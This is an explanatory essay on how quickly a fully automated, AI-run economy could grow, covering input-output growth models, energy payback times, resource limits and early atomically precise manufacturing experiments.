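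The two arguments are more compatible than they look. Like Binder, Jones and Tonetti let workers move between tasks, and their model produces an explosion once machines can do everything. Their results are slow mostly because machines take over the tasks gradually, whereas Binder starts with an AI that can already do nearly all of them. Jones and Tonetti also model the whole economy, including services. Binder considers only physical production, so whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect his calculation.

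In Lee's forecast, people keep 1 to 5% of each job. By Binder's arithmetic, industry could still grow 20-fold to 100-fold before it ran out of workers, if workers could move freely. A few unautomated tasks are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could soon manage without people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that industry could grow quickly while people still do those tasks.

### One chip, one solar panel and one robot

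Some people think AI could rebuild industry from almost nothing. They imagine that every human has died and that one AI, as clever as John von Neumann, is controlling a robot. In this scenario, the AI runs on a chip connected to a solar panel. The robot collects more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. The robot builds more robots from scavenged parts until there are enough to reopen mines and factories.

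Skeptics reply that the equipment would wear out first. They argue that power grids would fail within days or weeks without people to run them, and that robots depend on a worldwide supply of spare parts. A data centre does depend on the grid, but an AI with its own solar panel doesn't. Solar panels can work for around 30 years, and chips can last for decades if they stay cool and free of dust.

The robot is the weakest part of the plan. Whether the robots multiply depends on

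working life of a robot / working time needed to build its replacement.

If a robot works for 500 hours before it fails for good, and needs 1,000 hours to build another, each robot builds half a replacement on average and the robots die out. If it lasts 2,000 hours, it builds two. Nobody has measured either number for a robot that builds robots from scrap. Starting with one robot would be very risky, because a bad fall could end the recovery. Starting with thousands of robots and a warehouse of spare parts would be much safer, and an AI that planned ahead would probably have both.

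The plan also assumes that one chip could run such an AI, while today's leading models need many. Even then, robots that scavenged chips would still depend on a supply they couldn't replace. If they could find 100 million usable chips, and each new AI needed one, the number of AIs could double about 26 times before the chips ran out. To go further, they would have to restart a chip plant before the old chips failed, using the machines and manuals left there but with no people to ask for help.

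## How fast could a fully automated economy grow with today's methods?

If robots could do all the work in factories, mines and power stations, growth would depend on how quickly equipment could produce more equipment. Today it depends much more on people. Economists often approximate a country's output as K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is its equipment and buildings and L is its number of workers. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Doubling output would take eight times as much equipment and buildings, all of which would wear out and need replacing. Extra factories are therefore of little use without extra workers. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

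If factories could make workers, L could grow as fast as K, and doubling both would double output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economic models imply about this. In the simplest case, robots can replace people completely and output is

Y = AK + BL

where A is "how many machines a machine can build per year" and B is what one worker produces. Since L hardly changes, AK soon accounts for nearly all output, and it keeps growing as long as people reinvest some of it. Korinek describes a similar change in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Land limited production for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution made labour the limit instead. How fast an automated economy could grow depends mostly on the size of A.

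### Two quick estimates

Forethought estimates A in two ways, and both give a doubling time of about a year. One compares what factories own with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much as they own. Forethought prints both figures in billions, but they must be trillions. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing cannot be a five-thousandth of that. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio.

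Forethought gets from two years to one by assuming that very capable AI would make factories two to four times as productive. Without that assumption, its figures imply a doubling time of 1.4 years, because new machines can start making more machines before the two years are up. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the doubling time is 1.8 years.

The other estimate compares a robot's earnings with its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could do six times as much work, because it would work day and night and an AI would direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves. A robot that cost $100,000 would then earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months.

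But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory lasts ten years, its owner can spread the cost over ten years of robots. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to be built just as fast, and the price of each year's robots has to cover their cost. Forethought says this could make the factory's share of the cost ten times as large, and that building factories quickly also costs more. It raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. Forethought is less confident in this estimate than in the other, and it ultimately expects the first doublings to take "a few years".

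Neither estimate includes the whole supply chain. Machine factories use steel and electricity, so if they double, steelworks and power stations have to double too. A power station needs far more equipment per dollar of output than a machine factory does.

### Input-output tables

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to count all the suppliers, called an input-output table. It has a column for each industry. The column for cars shows how many cents of steel, electricity, glass and everything else go into a dollar of cars. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The US government still surveys businesses for these tables every five years. The latest set describes 2017, because the tables take years to compile. Companion tables show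 what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

John von Neumann, who also worked on self-copying machines, showed how to find the fastest steady growth that a set of recipes allows. The von Neumann growth rate assumes that people reinvest everything they produce. Every industry then grows at the same rate, and for each product

output = amount used up by industry + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in place

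where g is the growth rate. With hundreds of industries this becomes a matrix equation, (I − A − D)x = gBx. Here x lists the output of each industry, A the inputs each one uses up, D its replacements and B its equipment. (This A is a table of recipes, not the single number in Trammell and Korinek's formula.) The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which every industry can get what it needs.

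### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy produces only machines and energy. Making one machine a year takes 0.5 machines already in place and 0.2 units of energy. Making one unit of energy a year takes 2 machines in place and 0.1 units of energy. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

For every machine it makes in a year, the economy needs E units of energy, where

E = 0.2 + 0.1E, so E = 0.222.

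The number of machines it needs in place is

0.5 + 2 × 0.222 = 0.944.

So 0.944 machines produce one new machine a year, and the growth rate is 1 / 0.944 = 1.06 a year. Growth compounds continuously, because each new machine goes straight to work, so the doubling time is

ln 2 / 1.06 = 0.693 / 1.06 = 0.65 years,

or about eight months. If energy were free, machines could double in a little over four months. If a unit of energy needed 4 machines instead of 2, the economy would need 1.39 machines in place, the growth rate would fall to 0.72 and doubling would take 0.96 years. Doubling the equipment that energy needs makes the doubling time only 47% longer, since energy uses less than half of the machines to begin with. By the same logic, an input that needs only 2% of an economy's equipment could become twice as expensive and hardly slow growth at all.

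Wear and other uses of the machines also slow growth. If 10% of the machines wore out each year, the original economy would double in 0.72 years. If people took half of the new machines for other purposes, it would double in 1.3 years.

### Binder's growth rates

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation with 398 American industries. The table gives results for plants that run around the clock except for normal maintenance stops. Rows three to nine each change one thing from the second row, and the last two rows combine several changes.

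| What the calculation assumes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI needs computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Mines and oil wells need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Mines and oil wells need five times the equipment | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Buildings wait 6 months before use, equipment 5 weeks | 0.66 | 1.1 |
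| Buildings wait 2 years before use, equipment 6 months | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| All energy comes from solar panels with 4-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| All energy comes from nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Robot costs, twice the mining equipment and moderate delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| The same, with household consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

If plants kept their present hours, the last two doubling times would be 1.5 and 3 years. So with household consumption included, a doubling time of about two years depends largely on whether robots would keep the machines running all night.

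Robots matter little to the total, since making them would take only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with almost 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. Data centres would take another 0.5%, but computing could matter more than that share suggests. Binder assumes that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. He bases this on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed 100 times as much computing as Binder's central figure, a server would replace only 1.3 workers and take nearly five years to earn back its price. The tenfold test does not cover an increase that large. But the cost of any given AI ability falls quickly from year to year, so expensive computing would probably delay fast growth rather than prevent it.

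### Delays and consumption

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose equipment produces a times its own value each year, but new equipment has to wait T years before it can start work. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT).

With a = 0.8, the economy doubles in 0.87 years if there is no construction delay and in 1.84 years if there is a two-year delay. Making the equipment twice as productive cuts the doubling time to 0.43 years without the delay, but only to 1.28 years with it. An AI that improved every machine but couldn't speed up construction would therefore increase the growth rate by a much smaller percentage than it increased productivity.

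A two-year delay is long, though. The figures are average waits, which are about half the construction time because builders buy materials gradually, so a six-month wait corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, although the fastest, such as Tesla's in Shanghai, take much less. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build most structures in three to six months.

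Consumption is harder to predict because it depends on what the owners of the machines want. Binder uses a standard economic rule,

growth with consumption = (g − ρ) / η

where ρ is how heavily people discount the future each year and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Setting ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5 roughly reproduces the last row of the table. Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would give doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years.

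Alexander expects the fear of falling behind to make governments permit robot factories. The same fear could also push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvested everything would produce more than twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half. But if people controlled the machines and felt safe, they might well prefer to consume more of the output.

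### Copper and oil

Binder finds that most metals would hardly slow growth. Even the worst iron ores in use are about half as rich as the best, so an economy ten times today's size would need only 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of iron. Copper is scarcer, and the ore miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would mean mining roughly as much again as in all of history. Each additional tonne would then need about 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. In an economy ten times today's size, ores would contain only about 0.15% copper, and each additional tonne would need 3.3 times as much equipment as today.

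At a slightly lower grade, around 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains. Its atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times today's size is only 3.3 doublings away, so growth could not continue at that pace for long without relying less on copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

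Oil would run short first. People have already used about half of the 3,100 billion barrels recoverable with today's methods. Doubling the world's stock of equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain, and increasing it fivefold would take more than all of them. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

So the economy would probably have to switch to electricity early, and this slows growth more than the combined estimate in the table suggests. That estimate represents the switch by doubling the equipment for mines and oil wells, which lowers the growth rate to 0.70. When Binder directly models either solar power with batteries or nuclear power, the rate falls to between 0.45 and 0.50. With moderate delays as well, the economy would double in roughly 1.7 years if households consumed nothing, and in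 about 3.5 years if they consumed at the rate Binder assumes.

Four hours of batteries would not power a solar grid through the night, so a real grid would need more storage or another source of power. Wind does better, at 0.65, though that figure leaves out backup for calm days. A simpler solar design might also help. Binder expects an economy that uses ordinary equipment and no fossil fuels to double in closer to two years than one.

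### Why the first doubling takes several years

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17% of output in that mix, but 1.1% of American output today.

Suppose the two-industry economy starts with half a machine making machines and 20 machines making energy, most of it for households. At first, it makes one new machine and 10 units of energy a year. If households keep getting the same amount of energy and every new machine goes towards growth, machine output doubles every 0.65 years from the start. But total energy output takes 3.6 years to double, because the growing part of the economy starts out small. The next doubling takes 1.0 year and the one after that 0.8.

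*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this transition for the United States with 71 industries, starting on the day machines can do all the work. It keeps consumption from falling and measures growth by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and building power stations takes a lot of equipment. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years and again 1.4 years later. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first takes 6.7 years, and the second is not complete after ten years.

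Reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are using most of it, and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

In a simpler version of the model, starting with much less investment delays growth by only several years. Investors divert part of the country's output into a separate, fully automated industry. If they divert 13%, which is about what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less puts the automated industry only seven doublings behind, and each doubling takes a little over a year. Skeptics who expect most companies to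 hesitate therefore have good reason to predict a delay of several years, but not of many decades, provided that some investors could build the whole supply chain.

The 71-industry model also assumes a planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand. Real investors would make mistakes, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. But companies would probably have built many robots and data centres before full automation arrived, which would give the economy a better start than in the model.

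### Older methods and workplaces without people

Binder expects the true growth rate to be higher than these figures, because companies designed the methods of 2017 around human workers and their wages. A mine run by robots needs no managers' offices, staff lunches or truck cabs. If AI shortens construction as far as the fastest existing projects suggest, removing such things raises his estimate of the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, and the economy would double in about nine and a half months. He is more confident of this gain than of the others, since most of it comes from eliminating offices and other commercial buildings that would have no one in them.

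Binder also considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment in an economy that grows slowly. But if the economy doubled every year, it would be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, and the machine's output in its later years would be negligible by comparison. It would make more sense to build less durable machines and replace them. The gain is uncertain because it depends on how much engineers could save on each kind of equipment, and Binder's upper limits for these savings are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

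Better evidence comes from Binder's calculations of growth rates from American tables going back to 1947. They assume free labour and show that the rate has more than halved since then. Companies spent those decades replacing workers with machines, so they now own more equipment for each unit of output. That made sense while wages rose, but if robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery.

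Old methods can't make modern chips or robots, so Binder allowed a choice between old and new methods only for goods that have stayed similar. When he limited that choice to goods he could compare in physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and left out everything built for human workers, the modelled economy doubled in about seven and a half months. When he included more goods and the other savings, it doubled in less than five months. His central range is four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

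Industry once used these methods, so this is good evidence that the 2017 figures are not a ceiling. The lower end of the range is much less secure because it adds together several uncertain gains. Binder also did not repeat his calculations on copper, oil and electricity with the older methods.

### What the tables can't show

All of these figures assume full automation. Trammell told Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), that in a sense nobody has yet completely automated anything. Even for American computers and electronics, about half of the value across the whole supply chain comes from labour. If people remained essential for a few tasks, those tasks would limit growth, like Jones and Tonetti's weak links. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

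Holding recipes fixed is cautious because it rules out new technology. It is also optimistic, because it means assuming that a new plant run by robots works as well as an established one run by experienced people. Binder later added start-up times for 19 slow-starting industries, including chip-making and metals. His growth rate barely changed, but he assumed that AI would cut those times to about a third. Start-up could take much longer if the robots had to rediscover know-how that nobody had written down.

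The tables also record dollar values rather than physical quantities. Leontief's steel forecast suggests that dollar values are a good enough guide to bulk materials. They are a worse guide to specialised parts, because a table treats every dollar of an industry's output as interchangeable. The planetary reducers that limit robot production would be lumped into a broad category of gears and other machinery. Equipment data are coarser still, covering only about 70 industries, so the model gives an advanced chip plant the same ratio of equipment to output as the rest of the electronics industry. A shortage of the most advanced chip-making machines could delay growth for years without appearing in the results.

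Binder compared the American figures with those of 17 other rich countries, this time assuming free labour and present working hours. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data were unreliable, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, ranging from 1.0 in France to 1.8 in Germany. The result is therefore not unique to the United States, although he found no reliable data for China, where most of the robots would probably be made.

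The calculation assumes no outside trade, which is true of the world as a whole. For a single country, this means assuming it could make everything it now imports, using methods much like those in its own tables. A robot industry in a single desert zone, or even a single country, might take much longer to reach these rates if its neighbours refused to sell it chips.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post introducing an interview with Binder, accepts that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, since an input-output table can't be used to predict when robots will be able to mine ore or repair a power station. But the analyses do address whether factories and power stations can be built quickly enough for an economy to double every year or two, which some people doubt however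 good the workers are. On Binder's figures, they can be for the first few doublings if people reinvest heavily, though a switch to electricity makes it a close call.

### The economists' forecasts

Most economists expect far less growth than this. Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade. According to Binder, that forecast essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. It was a reasonable way to estimate what chatbots might do for office work, but it provides no evidence about an economy in which robots build robots, so it conflicts with annual doubling much less than it appears to.

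Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, though they do not estimate how likely such automation is. In their models, this speedup doesn't require automating everything. If machines could make more machines without people, the stock of machines could grow rapidly while restaurants and hospitals still needed staff. But people's consumption would then grow more slowly than the stock of machines, possibly much more slowly.

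They also test the objection that natural resources are limited. Owners of land, minerals and other natural resources receive less than 5% of the economy's income, which suggests that production depends only weakly on these resources. In the model, output then grows in proportion to K^0.95, where K is the amount of machinery, so doubling the machines raises output by 93% rather than 100%. If technology did not improve, an economy that at first doubled its machines in one year would take about 1.4 years to double them after ten doublings, and two years after twenty. This assumes that resources stay as easy to replace as they are now, which Binder's figures for oil and copper give some reason to doubt.

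Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel that economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting" and that individual predictions are not very useful. He would rather collect data on what people would buy if machines made nearly everything. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. Trammell thinks people would probably find new things to want, as they have since the Middle Ages, when the Mongols spent their wealth on horses and yurts. Without new wants, growth would continue at this pace only if someone, such as a government in an arms race, wanted more machines for another reason.

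## How much faster could better technology make it?

Binder's annual doubling assumes methods that factories use now or used in the past. An industry that had already doubled several times would probably have found better ones, because manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. An experience curve measures how much a product's unit cost falls each time total production to date doubles.

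Forethought uses experience curves to estimate how much growth would speed up. If a robot takes half as much equipment, material and energy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. The estimate depends mainly on how many times production has to double before these inputs per robot halve.

| Sector | Doublings of production before the cost halves |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
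| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

From these figures, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Suppose robots at first double once a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Nine doublings then take 5.25 years instead of nine. If the growth rate doubles after every k doublings, the total time approaches

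k + k/2 + k/4 + … = 2k years

however many doublings there are. That is two years if k is 1, and ten if k is 5. Robots can't multiply without limit in ten years, so the formula must fail at some point. Before it does, even moderate learning would save a lot of time.

The figure for robots is the least reliable in the table. It comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy data of its own. Halving the cost of robots alone would hardly change the growth rate, because they are a small part of Binder's fast-growing economy. Buildings, machine tools and power stations would also have to get cheaper for growth to speed up much, so the whole-economy figure of three is a better guide. Forethought warns that growth could stall if some essential kind of equipment improved more slowly than the rest.

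Experience curves also come from industries that grew over decades while researchers were improving the products, so it is hard to separate what manufacturers learned by making more from what researchers discovered. Ten doublings in five years might bring less improvement than ten over fifty years, unless AI also sped up the research.

Forethought extends the curves to the number of robots that Earth could power. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 10¹⁴ of them. That is a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids Forethought starts with. Over that increase, the slowest of its three curves cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days, the middle one to a few hours, and the fastest to less than a second. Nobody could build a robot in less than a second, so at least the fastest curve must flatten long before then.

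### Energy payback time

Energy gives a firmer limit. Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy spent on building it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would have a payback time of ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, the growth rate could be at most

g = 1 / P

where P is the payback time. The doubling time could then be no shorter than 0.69 × P, or about a week for this panel.

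The silicon panels in today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. An economy that ran on them could not keep doubling faster than about once every eight months, even if energy were the only limit on its growth.

Binder also calculated payback times for other industries. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to make enough of its own product to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. He assumed robots, plants running around the clock and no buildings for human workers. The payback time is about 18 days for steel, 29 days for machine tools and 40 days for oil and gas. If solar farms supply all the energy, electricity takes about 19 months, far longer than any other industry. The whole economy then doubles every 17 months, compared with about seven months when it burns fossil fuels. So improving the power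 system is the obvious way to try to speed up growth.

### A power system that lasts one year

Binder tried to find out how short the payback time could get. He allowed for decades of engineering progress but left out atomically precise manufacturing and other speculative technology. He chose solar power because fossil fuels are finite and would wreck the climate, and because nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

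Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make most materials. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least about 7 megajoules per kilogram of iron by any process. Carbon steel now takes about 13. Aluminium has a minimum of 29 and now takes 76, although part of that gap is fuel energy lost in generating the electricity. The most efficient iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Copper is an exception because the sulfur in its ore releases more energy when it oxidises than the metal takes to extract. Copper still takes 37 megajoules per kilogram, largely because miners have to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

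Even perfect processes would only cut the energy needed to build Binder's power system to a third or a quarter. Using less material saves much more. Today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass is there to protect them for that long. Short-lived equipment suits a fast-growing economy, so Binder designed his panels to last one year.

Binder's panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass-fronted panel, and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it delivers 40 watts on average over day and night. The panel alone therefore pays back its energy in

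4,100,000 / 40 ≈ 100,000 seconds,

or a little over a day.

Getting the power to where people or machines need it costs much more. In a system that sends electricity 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night, cables, pylons and voltage converters account for nearly two-thirds of the energy cost. The system's batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge, and the iron rusts when they discharge. They lose almost half the energy put into them, but their main ingredient is nearly free. Lithium batteries lose far less but need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

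Storage lengthens the payback time from 1.7 days to 4.3 if factories use the power on the spot, but shortens it from 12.3 days to 10.4 if the power is sent 1,000 kilometres. Without storage, the transmission line has to carry most of the day's energy around noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line that carries the same energy steadily.

### The energy spent on factories

The ten-day payback leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the power system. In today's economy that energy hardly matters, because a smelter works for decades. In an economy growing at a rate g, the average age of equipment is 1/g, so if the economy doubled every two weeks, the average smelter would be about 20 days old.

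Binder's example is a cell for smelting aluminium. Building one takes 2.6 million megajoules, and it needs about 16 days to turn out aluminium that took the same amount of energy to make. If the average cell is 20 days old, building the cells adds about 80% to the energy cost of aluminium. Binder worked through 36 processes in this way. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, they give

10.4g + 154g² = 1

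where g is the growth rate per day. The first term is the energy that goes directly into the power system, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is g = 0.054, which means a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen this to 16 days. Refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset can't produce anything until morning. Most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build, but those that run hottest would take up to five weeks because their furnace linings crack if they warm up too quickly.

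| Power system | Energy payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With delays as well (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

These figures assume that the mines, smelters and factories are next to each other. If materials waited 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would still be no more than about a month.

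### Why the whole economy might not keep up

Nobody yet makes several of the most important parts at scale. Pairs of perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder needs about 25% from a mass-produced film that survives a year outdoors. The catalyst in his batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The factory estimates are design targets that he produced with the AI model Claude, and his delivery fleet would need about a nineteenth as much equipment as today's trucking industry to do the same work. But the result doesn't depend much on such savings. When he assumed that factories and their suppliers would need as much equipment as they do today, the power system still doubled in 32 days.

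Some minerals would run short early. At about 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and engineers could probably design a panel without caesium.

The calculation is much stronger evidence about energy than about industry as a whole. In Binder's model of a fossil-fuelled economy, making all energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machinery and steel then limit growth. For the economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign nearly everything else as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar panel.

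Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. Making these requires long supply chains and complicated machines, so it is hard to work out the minimum equipment needed from physics. Chips could be a problem, judging by one of his own figures. The silicon switches in his power converters are much simpler than the processors that run AI, yet the factory that makes them would need 151 days to process as much energy as went into building it, nearly ten times as long as the aluminium cell.

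Such fast growth could not last long on Earth. If growth started with enough solar panels to supply the world's present energy use, eight or nine doublings would cover all the land. That would take about 17 months if each doubling took two months, or about four and a half months if each took 16 days. Shortening the doubling time from two months to 16 days would therefore save about a year, which is probably less than it would take to invent and test the faster machines.

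### Bacteria, flies and rats

Living things already copy themselves this quickly. According to Forethought, populations can double in hours for some bacteria, in days for fruit flies, and in about six weeks for rats in good conditions. Forethought takes days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could multiply. It gives more weight to flies and rats than to bacteria because flies and rats have brains and can respond to what they sense. A machine that could rebuild the economy would need at least those abilities.

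Flies and rats have sensors, muscles and something to control them, and they can make others like themselves in days or weeks. This is good evidence that physics allows a complicated machine to copy itself that quickly. Anyone who thinks self-copying machinery must take years to double has to explain why animals can do it so much faster.

Animals, however, have an advantage that a whole industry would lack. They eat food in which plants have already collected the energy and built the complex molecules, much as von Neumann's imaginary machine started with ready-made parts. But plants can also multiply fast. If one grain of wheat yields 40 grains after four months, it has doubled more than five times, or about once every three weeks. The fastest algae, which get their energy directly from sunlight, double every couple of hours in good conditions.

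The larger gap is in what organisms can make. Algae can't supply an electricity grid, form a rigid structure the size of a building or send energy over long distances. Wood and bone bear loads, but no organism makes copper cable, turbines or computer processors.

In response to the online essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one reader pointed out that animals turn air and simple feed into large bodies, and that an AI could control such bodies remotely, so they wouldn't need to be clever. Another replied that fruit flies prove much less than people claim, because either millions of fly-sized machines would have to join together without overheating, or each would need abilities that no fly has.

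Machine shops have the opposite strengths. They make hard, precise metal parts, and a good one can make most of the parts for another machine shop. A third reader guessed that this would take a shop about five years, largely because of repetitive jobs such as making screws. It would still have to buy its electronics, its hardest cutting tools and perhaps its bearings. The essay cites Carl Feynman's estimate that a self-copying robot factory could double in about five weeks, which is about 50 times faster. Nobody has built either system, so both figures are untested. The five-year guess is probably too slow for a whole economy, where specialized factories can make the screws.

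### Building with single atoms

Atomically precise manufacturing would combine the speed of small organisms with the hard materials of a machine shop. The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in detail in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He proposed what chemists call mechanosynthesis, in which tiny machines would press reactive molecules against a growing object so that each chemical bond formed exactly where the designer wanted it.

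Small machines can work quickly because their parts have less far to move. If an arm is a millionth as long as a person's and its tip moves at the same speed, it finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. If a machine made of a billion atoms could place a million atoms a second, it could build a copy of itself in about 17 minutes. But it would have to copy itself many times before it was useful. A single arm placing one carbon atom a second would take about 1.6 billion years to build a millionth of a gram.

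Researchers have been positioning single atoms with the scanning tunnelling microscope since 1990. It holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap, and researchers use the tip to push atoms around. Building upwards from the surface with strong bonds is harder, partly because researchers often can't control which atoms are at the end of the tip. A US Department of Energy project aims to make better tips by pulling off unwanted atoms one at a time.

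The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reversed the arrangement. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which molecules standing on a surface serve as the tools. A flat silicon chip replaces the metal tip, and the researchers build on the chip.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen places on a silicon chip. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. A layer of hydrogen kept the silicon from reacting, so they first removed two hydrogen atoms with a voltage pulse, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond. They then stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, exposing a pair of carbon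 atoms, and lined the tool up with the gap in the hydrogen. They moved the chip closer in steps shorter than half the length of the carbon pair, taking an image after each step. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the chip away, which broke the carbon's bond to the tool and left the pair on the chip.

The largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, arranged in an X. The team also attached carbon to carbon that was already in place, making four-atom chains that nobody had reported before. The structures lasted for days or weeks in the cold. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates from 84% to 97%, so the whole sequence would work about 70% of the time. Errors accumulate here as they do in robot assembly, so a machine of a billion atoms would need far lower error rates or a reliable way to repair mistakes.

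The same company has made progress on errors. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same kind of tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then made a tool for removing silicon by replacing a germanium atom in the old design with carbon and shortening the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They also used it to remove a stray atom, a simple kind of error correction, and to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

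They made 100 of those 163 attempts at 77 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can reach. The temperature would matter a great deal in a factory, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, but only about three joules from 77 kelvin. But the experiments at 77 kelvin only removed atoms, and a factory would also have to add them.

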